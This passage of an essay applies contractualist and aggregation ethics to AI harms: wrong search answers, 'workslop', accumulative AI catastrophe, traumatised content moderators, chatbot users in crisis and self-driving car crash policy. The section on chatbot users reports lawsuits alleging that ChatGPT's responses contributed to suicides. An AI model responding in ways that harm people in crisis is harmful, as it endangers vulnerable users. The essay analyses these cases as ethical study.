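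If everyone freely decided to have no more children, nobody would die early, and on Finneron-Burns's account the only ground for objection would be the psychological effects on those still alive. This possibility underlies D'Alessandro's worry about a very persuasive AI with a contractualist morality.

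## Small AI harms spread over very many people

Most of the harms that AI causes on an ordinary day are far smaller than a 1% risk of death. A search engine gives a wrong answer, a colleague sends a report that a chatbot wrote badly, or a website leaks an email address. These harms affect so many people that the total can be enormous. Whether critics of aggregation must dismiss them, as they seem bound to, depends on facts that the total leaves out. A person may suffer a small harm once or thousands of times, and small harms to different people sometimes lead to a grave one.

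### Wrong answers and workslop

For the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that appear above search results. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, 91% of the answers to a standard set of factual questions were correct in February 2026, up from 85% in October. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search produced an Overview and 9% were wrong, people would get about 51 million wrong answers an hour.

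*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) points out that the true number of errors is hard to estimate because not every search produces an Overview. Everyday questions may also be easier or harder than those in the test. The Decoder adds that the test, which covered 4,326 searches, didn't check whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, so we can't tell how many of the errors left people worse off than searching without AI would have.

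Researchers at BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab measured a different harm from "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks finished but that somebody else has to fix. In their survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, reported by Fortune (2025), 40% had come across workslop in the previous month, and each instance took just under two hours to deal with. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 per employee per month, and at over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These estimates are consistent if only about 40% of the workers bear the $186 and the rest lose nothing.

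The two-hour figure also overstates the time lost to AI. One of the researchers told AB magazine that people would have spent only about 20 minutes less if the sender hadn't used AI. By that estimate, AI accounts for about a sixth of the two hours.

### One small harm each

Suppose a wrong answer misleads a billion people once, and each loses five minutes. The total is 83 million hours, the equivalent of about 240 deaths. But as with the lost hour, under both the minimax rule and limited aggregation, the regulator should save one dying patient rather than prevent this loss.

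Under limited aggregation, the minutes still count against other small harms. Suppose the alternative to fixing the wrong answer is to spare 50 million people an hour on hold. The harms on both sides are then added up, and the totals favor fixing the wrong answer. The minimax rule favors helping the callers, because each of them would lose an hour, while the wrong answer takes only five minutes from each person.

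Critics of aggregation can therefore agree that companies should fix such errors. A company deciding whether to improve its search engine usually has to weigh its users' time against its own costs, and nobody's life is at stake. These critics would disregard the small claims mainly when a public body could spend the same money on saving a life.

The minimax rule also has difficulty with small benefits shared by many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Parfit's in which everyone, including a woman called Blue, faces 100 days of pain. We can spare Blue all 100 days, or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. The rule favors helping Blue alone, because she would get 90 fewer days of relief under the second option, while everyone else would get only 10 fewer under the first. Parfit thought this conclusion was clearly false. Limited aggregation can avoid it, because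 10 days is a ninth of 90, which is large enough for the smaller losses to be added together.

### The same person, again and again

The separateness of persons gives us no reason to ignore small harms that all happen to the same person. If AI systems waste ten minutes of your time every day for the rest of your life, you lose 1/144 of your remaining time. The next table shows what such losses add up to for someone with 40 years to live.

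| Time wasted each day | Total over 40 years | Share of a death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 243 hours | 1/1,440 |
| 10 minutes | 2,433 hours | 1/144 |
| 30 minutes | 7,300 hours | 1/48 |
| 1 hour | 14,600 hours | 1/24 |

With a threshold of one-fiftieth, a daily loss can be weighed against a death once it reaches 29 minutes. The sacrifice test also suggests that a loss of this size should count. A person must give up half an hour once to save a stranger's life, but few people would say that they must give up half an hour every day for 40 years. However, the cut-off is sharp. If 100 million people each lose 28 minutes a day, then under limited aggregation their losses don't count at all against one death. If they each lose 29 minutes, their losses are equivalent to about two million deaths.

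Contractualists have their own reason to look at the whole series, since they judge principles rather than single acts. They ask what it would be like to live under a principle, including everything else it allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies this to rescues. Scanlon thinks we must prevent something very bad from happening to someone if it takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Each rescue requires little, but a person who kept meeting people in need could end up sacrificing a great deal.

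The same reasoning applies to AI companies. Suppose 200 online services each waste three seconds of your day with an unhelpful chatbot. Each service wastes only about 12 hours of your time over 40 years. But a principle that permits any service to do this permits all of them to do it, and together they waste ten minutes a day, or about 2,433 hours over the same period. You can object to that loss on your own behalf, without appealing to anyone else's.

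A person's complaint about AI also has to be reduced by what they gain from it. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* describes a survey of more than 1,100 American users of AI at work by Zapier, a company that sells automation software. The average employee spent four and a half hours a week correcting AI output. Over a 40-year career, at 48 working weeks a year, that comes to 8,640 hours, which is more than a fiftieth of a death. But 92% of the workers said that AI made them more productive, and anyone who saves more time with AI than they lose to it has no complaint on balance.

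Workslop is harder to excuse, because the sender saves time and a colleague loses it. If ten people each save 15 minutes by sending Maria work that takes her two hours in total to fix, the group saves half an hour overall. Adding up the hours favors allowing this, but Maria still has the strongest complaint, so a critic of aggregation takes the harm more seriously here than someone who adds up the hours.

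Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, argues that the limits on adding harms across people sometimes apply within a single life too. He had earlier held that two years of excruciating torture would be worse than mild discomfort throughout a life of any length. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, replies to that earlier claim by describing a life of tasteless food, unfulfilling relationships, a tedious job, a dirty one-room apartment and a permanent hangnail. Such a life may not be worth living. If so, it is worse than a very long and mostly happy life that includes two years of torture, even though none of its harms is remotely like torture.

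Norcross admits that this doesn't prove a hangnail alone could be as bad. But it makes it hard to insist that minor harms can never add up to a major one within a life. Small AI harms could affect someone's work, friendships and leisure at once, like the troubles in the drab life he describes, though wasting ten minutes a day would come nowhere near ruining any of these.

Adding up small harms can also underestimate the harm to one person. Suppose one website leaks someone's address, another their date of birth and a third their first school. Each leak alone may do almost no harm, but a thief who combines the three details might be able to open a bank account in that person's name. The victim then has a complaint about fraud, which is much stronger than three complaints about minor leaks.

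### When small harms cause a grave one

Small harms to different people can also combine by causing something much worse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. An accumulative catastrophe develops as follows:

1. Many different AI systems do local damage. Some spread fake videos, for example, while others help criminals break into household devices.
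2. The damage spreads to connected parts of society. Each system affects only some of them, whereas a superintelligence might reach everything.
3. Different kinds of damage make one another worse. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance.
4. The economy and political institutions gradually lose their ability to recover from shocks.
5. A shock that a healthier society could have absorbed sets off a collapse that nobody can reverse.

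In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, the shock is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated trading has already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, so governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

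Kasirzadeh supports this chain with cases in which small failures spread, as when one trading error sets off a series of automated trades or the loss of one power station brings down others. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly a local crisis can disrupt the whole world. These examples support the second and third steps but give much less support to the last, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic and past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, but connections also help societies recover, because unaffected countries can send aid.

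The 2040 story is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh concedes that researchers still need to model these feedback loops and check the models against historical data and experiments. It is also unclear which warning signs would show that a society was close to collapse.

The workslop survey offers a little evidence about how minor harms affect trust. About half of the employees considered colleagues who had sent them workslop less creative, capable or reliable, as a later article in Fortune (2025) reported. A third had told teammates about it, which made people less willing to work with the sender again. But trusting a careless colleague less is often sensible, and it may push the colleague to do better. It is also very different from a society losing trust in its courts or elections.

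If Kasirzadeh is right, opponents of aggregation have a strong reason to worry about small harms. If a build-up of these harms gave everyone a 1% chance of an early death, each person would have a substantial claim, even without adding up different people's wasted minutes. The number of small harms would matter because it affected the chance of a collapse.

The sum of many small AI harms would be a poor measure of the danger they pose. Taking $12.50 from everyone on Earth wouldn't cause an economic collapse, but losing much less could be disastrous if the losses fell on a few important banks. A hundred million wrong AI answers about football might do no lasting damage, while a hundred thousand about where to vote could discredit an election. A regulator worried about small harms accumulating would need to know where the errors occur as well as how many there are.

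### From headaches to a death

None of this helps people who really do suffer only one slight harm each. Norcross (1997) gives the best argument that their losses can together outweigh a death. He builds a chain of progressively milder harms. Enough cases of severe mutilation are worse than one death, enough cases of a slightly milder harm are worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and mild sprains down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then enough headaches are worse than a death.

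One way to resist is to deny one of the links, as Dale Dorsey does. He holds that any harm that interferes with someone's major life projects is worse than any number of harms that don't. Schönherr (2018), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, objects with the case of Bob, who wants to be a trombonist. We can either let Bob get headaches that force him to take up the flute, his second choice, or give everyone on Earth headaches not quite bad enough to upset their plans. Letting Bob switch to the flute is clearly better. Dorsey's rule would also imply that AI forcing one illustrator into a second-choice career is worse than any amount of wasted time.

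Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a shorter argument with only two premises:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each has a moderate headache for 24 hours.

Together, the two premises imply that it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have headaches. The argument for the first premise uses a case in which we can direct a poisonous gas either at one person, who will certainly die, or towards five million people, who will each run a small risk of death. About five of them would die, and the chance that nobody would is less than 1%. The argument for the second premise is that we think it reasonable to drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller, even though driving carries a small risk of death.

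The second premise is plausible. For someone with 40 years left to live, such a risk reduces life expectancy by only about 21 minutes, which most people would give up to avoid a day-long headache.

### A formula for harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, try to define harm precisely enough to compare the options open to an AI system or a policymaker. Let *u* be how well a person actually fares, *u*′ how well they would have fared under an alternative, and *d* a default level that they could reasonably expect. If the choice caused the outcome, the harm compared with that alternative is

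max(0, min(*d*, *u*′) − *u*).

The total harm to the person is the largest of these values across all the alternatives. Because the formula includes a default, not every missed benefit counts as a harm. A waiter who would normally get a $20 tip isn't harmed by getting $20, even if the diner could have tipped $30.

When the outcome is uncertain, the harm in each possible situation *s* is multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability *p*ₛ:

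weighted expected harm = Σₛ *w*(*p*ₛ) × harmₛ.

If *w*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected harm. People often ignore or exaggerate small probabilities, and other choices of *w* can represent this.

Beckers and colleagues consider a company choosing how fast its driverless cars should go. At the speed limit, the risk of a fatal crash is one in a million per trip, while at 80% of the limit it is half that. They count a slower trip as 0.1 units worse than a fast one and a death as about a million units worse. Driving at the limit therefore gains 0.1 units per trip but adds 0.5 units of expected harm, yet most people prefer it. Setting *w* to zero for such tiny probabilities matches this preference, but it also means that one more passenger dies in every two million trips.

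Beckers and colleagues explain Norcross's argument in the same way. Most people seem to think that a death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are worse than the risks, and the risks are worse than a death. Beckers and colleagues deny that this is a cycle, because the headaches are compared with the risk of driving and the death with the risk from an unfamiliar gas. People are used to driving and treat its danger as almost zero, but they exaggerate the danger of the gas. The order from worst to least bad is then the gas, the death, the headaches and the driving, which is consistent.

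This may well explain how people react, but it doesn't defeat the argument. Both premises still hold if we use the true probabilities for both risks, because the gas still kills about five people instead of one, and driving still shortens each person's life expectancy by only 21 minutes. The weighting also can't explain why a death should be worse than any number of headaches. If we just add up the harms, five million headaches outweigh a death as soon as each is as bad as losing about four minutes of life.

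To do that, they also add a penalty α to the total harm if some identifiable group suffers much more on average than the whole population. The group can be a minority, a neighbourhood or a single person. The penalty therefore applies to a policy that lets one known person die, but not to one that gives everybody a headache.

In the regulator's case, letting the ten named patients die counts as a loss of 3.5 million hours plus the penalty α, while taking an hour from each of 100 million people counts as a loss of 100 million hours. The patients take priority if α is more than 96.5 million hours. If 200 million people stood to lose an hour, α would have to be more than 196.5 million. Whatever fixed value α has, a large enough number of lost hours would outweigh the patients' deaths. And if both options kill an identifiable person, the penalty applies to both and cancels out, leaving only a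 comparison of sums.

### What critics of aggregation can reply

Many critics would reject Norcross's starting point because his premises concern which outcomes are better, while contractualists ask which acts are wrong. Dougherty reworks the argument to answer this objection in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013).

Suppose someone has swallowed poison. One antidote is certain to save them but leaves them with a headache. Another also cures the headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to save them. If that risk is small enough, you may give the second antidote. You may then do the same for each later patient, because each dose affects only the person who takes it. After enough billions of patients, about one in every billion will almost certainly have died, and the rest will have been spared a headache. A series of permitted choices will then have produced the kind of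 result that critics of aggregation say you may not choose directly.

Dougherty doesn't say which belief we should give up. The ex ante view offers a way to keep both, because the second antidote, like the vaccine, is in each patient's interest beforehand, while letting a known person die is not in that person's interest. Dougherty asks why those earlier prospects should matter so much to the patient who actually dies.

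On the ex ante view, the first premise of Norcross's argument is false. The one person facing certain death has a far stronger claim than anyone facing a one-in-a-million risk, so we should let the gas drift towards the five million, even though about five of them will die. If limited aggregation is applied ex post, the first premise is true but the second is false, because some of the five million drivers are almost certain to die and headaches don't count against a death. On Francis's view, both premises are true but the death still takes priority over the headaches, which produces a cycle. Each reply avoids Norcross's conclusion but has a problem that already appeared in the cases of Ted, the vaccine and the regulator's ranking.

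Schönherr also questions Voorhoeve's reason for leaving out small claims, which rests on how far people may favor themselves. A man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but an official who can save only one should save the life. The man can accept this because the official has no special reason to care about his arm. Voorhoeve uses self-concern only to decide which claims the official should add up, but it is still unclear why a limit on self-concern should determine which claims a neutral regulator leaves out.

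Norcross thinks that most of us already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, and its main drawback would be slower journeys, yet few people think the government must impose one. In *Comparing Harms* he considers eight possible differences between going without that limit and letting someone die to prevent headaches, including that nobody can identify the victims and that drivers choose the risk and share the benefits.

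Contractualists most need the appeal to shared benefits, since it lets them justify the higher speed limit to each driver. But Norcross points out that some victims never go near a car and die from the pollution caused by burning more fuel. If they gain nothing from faster traffic, the ex ante view gives them a complaint, though usually a weak one, because each faces only a small risk. Someone who never uses AI but lives beside a power station that supplies a data centre could have the same complaint, and time saved by other people wouldn't improve that person's prospects.

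## Severe AI harms that fall on a few people

Refusing to add up harms protects Jones in the Transmitter Room, where the rescuers know who he is and how badly he is suffering. On the ex ante view, it doesn't always protect people who suffer badly so that an AI product can save others a little trouble. Companies and regulators usually have to decide about a product before it hurts anyone, and on this view a person then has a strong claim only if their own risk is high. Some people, such as workers who screen violent videos, face a high risk from the start. Other victims are a few among hundreds of millions of users, and nobody can name them until the harm has happened.

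### Content moderators in Nairobi

When someone reports a violent video on Facebook, a person often has to watch it and decide whether to take it down. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that an outsourcing company called Sama did most of this work for Africa, under contract to Facebook's owner, Meta. Similar workers label disturbing material so that AI systems can learn from it. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators working for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

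A group of 185 former Sama moderators is suing Meta and Sama. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of them volunteered for a psychological assessment by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He classed 81% of those he assessed as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) adds that symptoms had lasted at least a year after the moderators left the job, and that at least 40 of them were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication.

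The people assessed had volunteered and stood to gain from a lawsuit, and the reports mention no comparison group. But 81% of the 144 people assessed is about 117, so even if every claimant who skipped the assessment was healthy, 63% of the 185 claimants would have severe PTSD.

Suppose each new moderator has a 63% chance of severe PTSD, and that the illness makes five years of life a fifth worse, which is equivalent to losing one year. The expected loss is then about 5,500 hours per moderator. Suppose also that their work spares each of three billion users an hour's worth of distress. The users gain three billion hours in total, while 185 moderators lose about one million, so adding up the hours favors the work by nearly 3,000 to one. Under both the minimax rule and limited aggregation, the moderators' claims prevail because an hour is tiny compared with 5,500. The ex ante and ex post views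 give the same answer because each moderator's risk is so high.

The moderators' complaint doesn't mean that moderation has to stop, because moderators also remove videos of child abuse and incitement to violence, and the people those videos endanger have strong claims too. The complaint is more convincing as an objection to how the companies organised the work. According to Odongo, moderators had 70 seconds to judge each item, later cut to 50. They earned about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for moderators in some other countries. Their medical cover was worth roughly $390, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from telling a therapist what had caused their symptoms. Meta told CNN that its contracts with outsourcing firms set expectations about counselling, training and fair pay, and that moderators can blur graphic images or view them in black and white.

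Better conditions would cost each user very little. According to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, the moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation. That is about 53 cents for each of three billion users. Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* gives a much lower figure, 25.9 billion Kenyan shillings, or about $200 million.

Meta could reply that the moderators chose the job. Scanlon thinks people have a weaker complaint about a danger if they had ample warning and a real opportunity to avoid it. But the moderators dispute how free their choice was, and their allegations include human trafficking and modern slavery. They can also object to unfair treatment, apart from any injury, as moderators for Meta in Barcelona have. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a contractor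 laid off 2,062 workers in 2025, more than half of whom had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

The Kenyan litigation has moved slowly. A former moderator, Daniel Motaung, brought the first case in 2022, and the larger group followed. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators, but lost an appeal on this point in September 2024. A judge later refused to suspend the larger case while Meta turned to the Supreme Court. He was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026, but postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a suit by 30 former moderators for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million).

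In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, renewed the call for compensation. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, writes that the legal fight is testing whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for people it never formally employed. The moderators have a strong moral claim because everyone could tell in advance which group was in danger, but that claim hasn't brought them a quick legal remedy.

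### Chatbot users in crisis

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been in crisis without a chatbot, and the figures don't measure how many ChatGPT helped or harmed.

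Some families say that ChatGPT contributed to a death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against the company in California, four of them over suicides.

To see how the different views treat such deaths, suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 800 million users die each year because of how it responds to them. A safeguard would prevent all 100 deaths, but it would also interrupt harmless conversations and waste ten minutes of each user's time a year. As before, each death takes away 350,000 hours.

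| How we count | For the safeguard | Against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 35 million hours in total | 133 million hours in total | Reject |
| Ex ante, all users equally at risk | 2.6 minutes each | 10 minutes each | Reject |
| Ex ante, all the risk falls on 1.2 million recognisable users | 29 hours for each of them | 10 minutes for each other user | Adopt |
| Ex post | Almost a whole death | 10 minutes each | Adopt |

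The second row shows how the ex ante view can deny priority to people who suffer severe harm. If nobody can tell who is vulnerable, every user expects the safeguard to take more time than it adds to their life expectancy, so nobody has a claim to it. The 100 people who die get no more protection than if we added up the hours.

The third row uses the same 100 deaths but assumes that the company can recognise who is in danger. It could then apply the safeguard to those 1.2 million people alone, which would take 200,000 hours in total and be justified even under full aggregation. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, which suggests that recognition is sometimes possible.

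Recognising vulnerable users also has drawbacks. In the example, only one in 12,000 flagged users would have died without protection, so protection gives each of them an average of 29 extra hours of life. That easily justifies showing them a helpline number or switching to a more careful model, but it might not justify sending the police to their home. The company would also have to monitor everyone's conversations to find the people at risk.

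A version of the ex ante view that relied only on what the company knew would also reward it for not identifying vulnerable users. As long as the company couldn't tell them apart from other users, each would have a claim worth 2.6 minutes. Kumar's version avoids this problem because it considers how often people in the same position are harmed. A suicidal teenager then has a strong claim whether or not the company has built a system to detect such users.

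The ex post verdict changes if the chatbot also prevents suicides. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a similar case in which speeding ambulances will kill one person, but two people will die if ambulances have to drive like everyone else. The strongest complaint on each side is a death, and Endörfer uses Scanlon's tie-breaker to argue that the second person's complaint favors letting ambulances speed. He would not let them run red lights to deliver cold medicine. By the same reasoning, an ex post theorist could accept a chatbot that prevented more suicides than it caused, but not one that caused 100 deaths and otherwise only saved people time.

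### Self-driving cars and the people they kill

Self-driving cars are more like the ambulances, since they can prevent the same kind of harm that they cause. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, compared their own company's crash record over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers. The cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 92% fewer causing injury to pedestrians, and 82% fewer causing injury to cyclists. The distance was too short to measure deaths separately, since Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven.

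Suppose a country of 340 million people replaces human drivers with self-driving cars, and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. Some of the 10,000 would have survived under the old system. On the ex ante view, these people have no claim against the change if everyone shares the risk equally, because each person's life expectancy rises by about 31 hours for every year of safer roads. On the ex post view, people die under either system, so the strongest complaints on each side are equally strong. Under limited aggregation, the number of deaths then breaks the tie in favor of self-driving cars.

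The views can reach different verdicts if the danger shifts to a particular group. Suppose the cars raise the annual risk of death for a million cyclists by one in 100,000. Ten more cyclists die each year, and each cyclist loses 3.5 hours in expectation, much less than the 31 hours other people gain, so the ex ante view permits the change. If the cyclists' risk rises by one in 5,000 instead, each of them loses 70 hours. The minimax rule then forbids the change, which would kill 200 more cyclists but save 30,000 lives overall. Limited aggregation permits it because a gain of 31 hours is large enough, compared with a loss of 70, for everyone else's gains to be added together. Waymo's figures suggest that the real danger to cyclists is falling, so this conflict may not arise.

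If self-driving cars are safer for everybody, people who insist on driving may be the ones who need to justify themselves. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey argue that driving will become wrong once self-driving cars are as available, affordable and useful as ordinary ones and impose less risk on others. They compare it to drunk driving because in both cases the driver could reach the same destination with no greater burden while putting other people in less danger.

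This argument doesn't require adding up harms. If a driver gives up nothing by switching, even a tiny extra risk gives one pedestrian a stronger complaint than any the driver has. But many people enjoy driving, and one sober driver adds very little to any one pedestrian's risk. Bhargava and Berkey say that a 5% or 10% greater risk is significant when drivers impose it on large populations, which may seem to rely on adding up risks across people. A contractualist can reach a similar result without doing so by assessing a principle that lets everyone drive, since each pedestrian then faces the extra risk from every car.

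### Who should bear the risk of a crash?

Even a very safe self-driving car will sometimes be unable to avoid hitting someone. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* starts from a form of limited aggregation modelled on Voorhoeve's. A car that followed this principle would cause a rock slide that destroys a thousand parked cars rather than permanently damage one cyclist's arm.

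Kauppinen thinks this rule applies only when nobody involved bears special responsibility for the danger. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party leap over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by swerving onto a footpath and endangering Sven, who is walking back to work. Swerving would put one person at risk instead of three, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong because the students, unlike Sven, chose to do something reckless. If the three were marathon runners who had followed a misleading sign, he thinks the driver should swerve towards the one pedestrian.

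The students don't deserve to die. Kauppinen's claim is that they are *liable* to the harm, meaning that directing it at them would not violate their rights. People can become liable without doing anything blameworthy if three conditions hold:

1. They acted voluntarily.
2. They were in a position to know that the act carried a non-negligible risk of creating a dangerous situation.
3. They could have done something else without unreasonable cost to themselves or others.

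This can count against people who own self-driving cars. Jerry maintains his car carefully, but a freak fault sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit Janey or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Both face the same harm, so their complaints are equally large. Kauppinen thinks that Jerry is slightly liable, since he chose to use a machine that he knew could endanger others, and that the car should usually direct more of the risk at him. It might even choose by lottery, with a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance for Janey.

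A human driver in Jerry's position might be allowed to save herself by not steering into the ravine, because morality arguably lets us give our own lives extra weight. That permission doesn't cover the person who programs the car, who is a stranger to both Jerry and Janey. So, on Kauppinen's view, automation can make it wrong to favor the person in the car even where a driver would have been allowed to.

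Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that Jerry did nothing different from any other owner and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck may free Jerry from blame, but that somebody has to bear the harm that results from his choice to travel by car, and that it's fairer for Jerry to bear it than Janey. This answer is harder to accept if Bhargava and Berkey are right that people who travel by car will have a duty to use self-driving ones. Jerry would then be liable even though he chose the kind of car that is safest for everyone else. Under Kauppinen's third condition, Jerry would not be liable if he had no reasonable alternative, for example because a disability kept him from using public transport.

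Some buyers might refuse a car that would sacrifice them. Bhargava and Berkey reply that as long as self-driving cars are generally safer, even a completely impartial car leaves its occupants at less risk than if they drove themselves. Their prospects would improve overall, even with the small chance of a crash like Jerry's.

Kauppinen also doubted that cars could tell a reckless student from a lost runner. When he wrote, self-driving cars still sometimes misread traffic lights, and he suggested that human drivers might take over in places full of pedestrians. AI systems have become much better at interpreting what people are doing, so this worry is probably weaker. But a car would still have to judge somebody's responsibility within a fraction of a second, and a wrong judgment could kill an innocent person.

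### One car or the whole fleet

A driver in an emergency makes one choice, while a company that programs a million cars makes the same choice for all of them. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks on whose behalf an AI system should decide, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The system could stand in for the individual user, or for a designer or regulator who controls many such systems.

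In Thoma's main example, a self-driving car is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, the person may fall in front of it. If it changes lanes, a car carrying two people may crash into it, killing both of them.

| Choice | Risk | Expected deaths, one case | Expected deaths, 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.3% chance that the pedestrian dies | 0.003 | 300 |
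| Change lanes | 0.1% chance that both people in the other car die | 0.002 | 200 |

Thoma thinks that many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and that this caution is neither irrational nor immoral. But over 100,000 independent cases, always changing lanes is almost certain to kill fewer people, so the cautious choice looks unreasonable from a regulator's perspective. The same applies to a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Saving the one is respectable if the centre faces the choice only once. Over 100 such choices, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 whom the safe option would save.

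Contractualists have a different reason for changing lanes. The pedestrian faces a 0.3% risk and each person in the other car faces only 0.1%, so the pedestrian has the strongest individual claim. The driver's dread of killing two people at once reflects a concern about a group, since dying together would be no worse for either person than dying alone.

Even so, contractualists can't ignore the difference between one car and a fleet. Suppose the other car carries four people instead of two. Changing lanes then means 0.004 expected deaths, against 0.003 for staying, but the pedestrian still faces three times as much risk as anyone else. The car should therefore still change lanes under the ex ante minimax rule. Over 100,000 cases, this would kill about 400 people instead of 300. If everyone is equally likely to end up in each position, a policy of staying in lane would make everyone safer,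 and before setting out they could all reasonably ask the company to adopt it.

The right answer depends on when the company has to justify itself. Frick's decomposition test, which judges each action at the time someone performs it, seems to favor the pedestrian whom the car is about to pass. But a programmer made the decision long before the car met that pedestrian, so it isn't clear that the manoeuvre counts as a separate action. This difficulty is smaller with human drivers, because nobody decides in advance how all of them will react.

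Thoma sees drawbacks in both perspectives. If cars act for their users, people who reasonably disagree about risk could each choose their own settings, but more people would almost certainly die. If cars act for designers or regulators, users may have to live with a death caused by a choice they would never have made, and companies gain control over decisions that drivers used to make. She doesn't think we can avoid the problem by sharing responsibility between users and designers, because the two perspectives can require different programs and a car can run only one.

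Her case for the fleet perspective assumes that the emergencies are independent. But cars that run the same software may all misjudge the same situation, perhaps after a faulty update. One hundred thousand correlated errors could produce a much worse result than the average, and a cautious regulator would have reason to care about that risk even when considering the whole fleet.

### People who can only lose

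Everyone in these driving cases might benefit from safer roads. Endörfer is more concerned with people who bear an activity's risks but get none of its benefits. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who will never fly but lives under a busy flight path. Ten million people are in the same position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so we can expect about ten injuries. Jeb is one of those injured, and loses his left arm. A farmer who lives beneath an AI delivery service's drones but never uses the service could be in Jeb's position.

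On the ex ante view, air travel is permissible, since each farmer's tiny risk is a weaker complaint than a passenger's loss of the chance to fly. On the ex post view, somebody will almost certainly lose a limb, so air travel is wrong unless the victims receive enough compensation. Suppose $500,000 would make up for Jeb's injury in full. There are two ways to pay:

- **After the injury.** Each victim receives $500,000, and nobody else receives anything.
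- **Before the injury.** Each of the ten million people at risk receives 50 cents, and victims get nothing more.

Each scheme costs about $5 million and is worth 50 cents in expectation to each person at risk. People who don't mind risk have no reason, judging by their prospects, to prefer the first scheme, and they would prefer the second if it paid them a dollar each. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb, who has just lost an arm, that his dollar settled the matter. He considers this a serious objection to the ex ante view.

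Endörfer considers the reply that most people dislike risk and would prefer to be insured. He answers that a somewhat larger advance payment, such as $10,000, could overcome that preference. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion. If 300 million passengers shared the bill, each would owe about $333, compared with less than two cents for compensating the victims afterwards. The passengers could reasonably object to the difference. His answer works better if the payment is a few dollars, which might be enough for someone facing only a one-in-a-million risk.

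Defenders of the ex ante view can also say that we have a duty to help Jeb once he is injured. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, it leaves Jeb much worse off than he needs to be. If it is as generous as full compensation, it makes air travel acceptable on the ex post view too, so the ex ante view loses its advantage of being less restrictive. But the ex ante view is still less restrictive about risks of death, which no payment can make up for. Its defenders could therefore accept a generous duty to help the injured without giving up the main reason for holding the view.

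The distinction also matters for content moderators. Higher wages compensate everyone who takes the risk, including those who stay healthy, while treatment and damages go to those who become ill. Endörfer's charge of callousness could apply to a company that paid a small bonus for dangerous work and then left sick employees to look after themselves.

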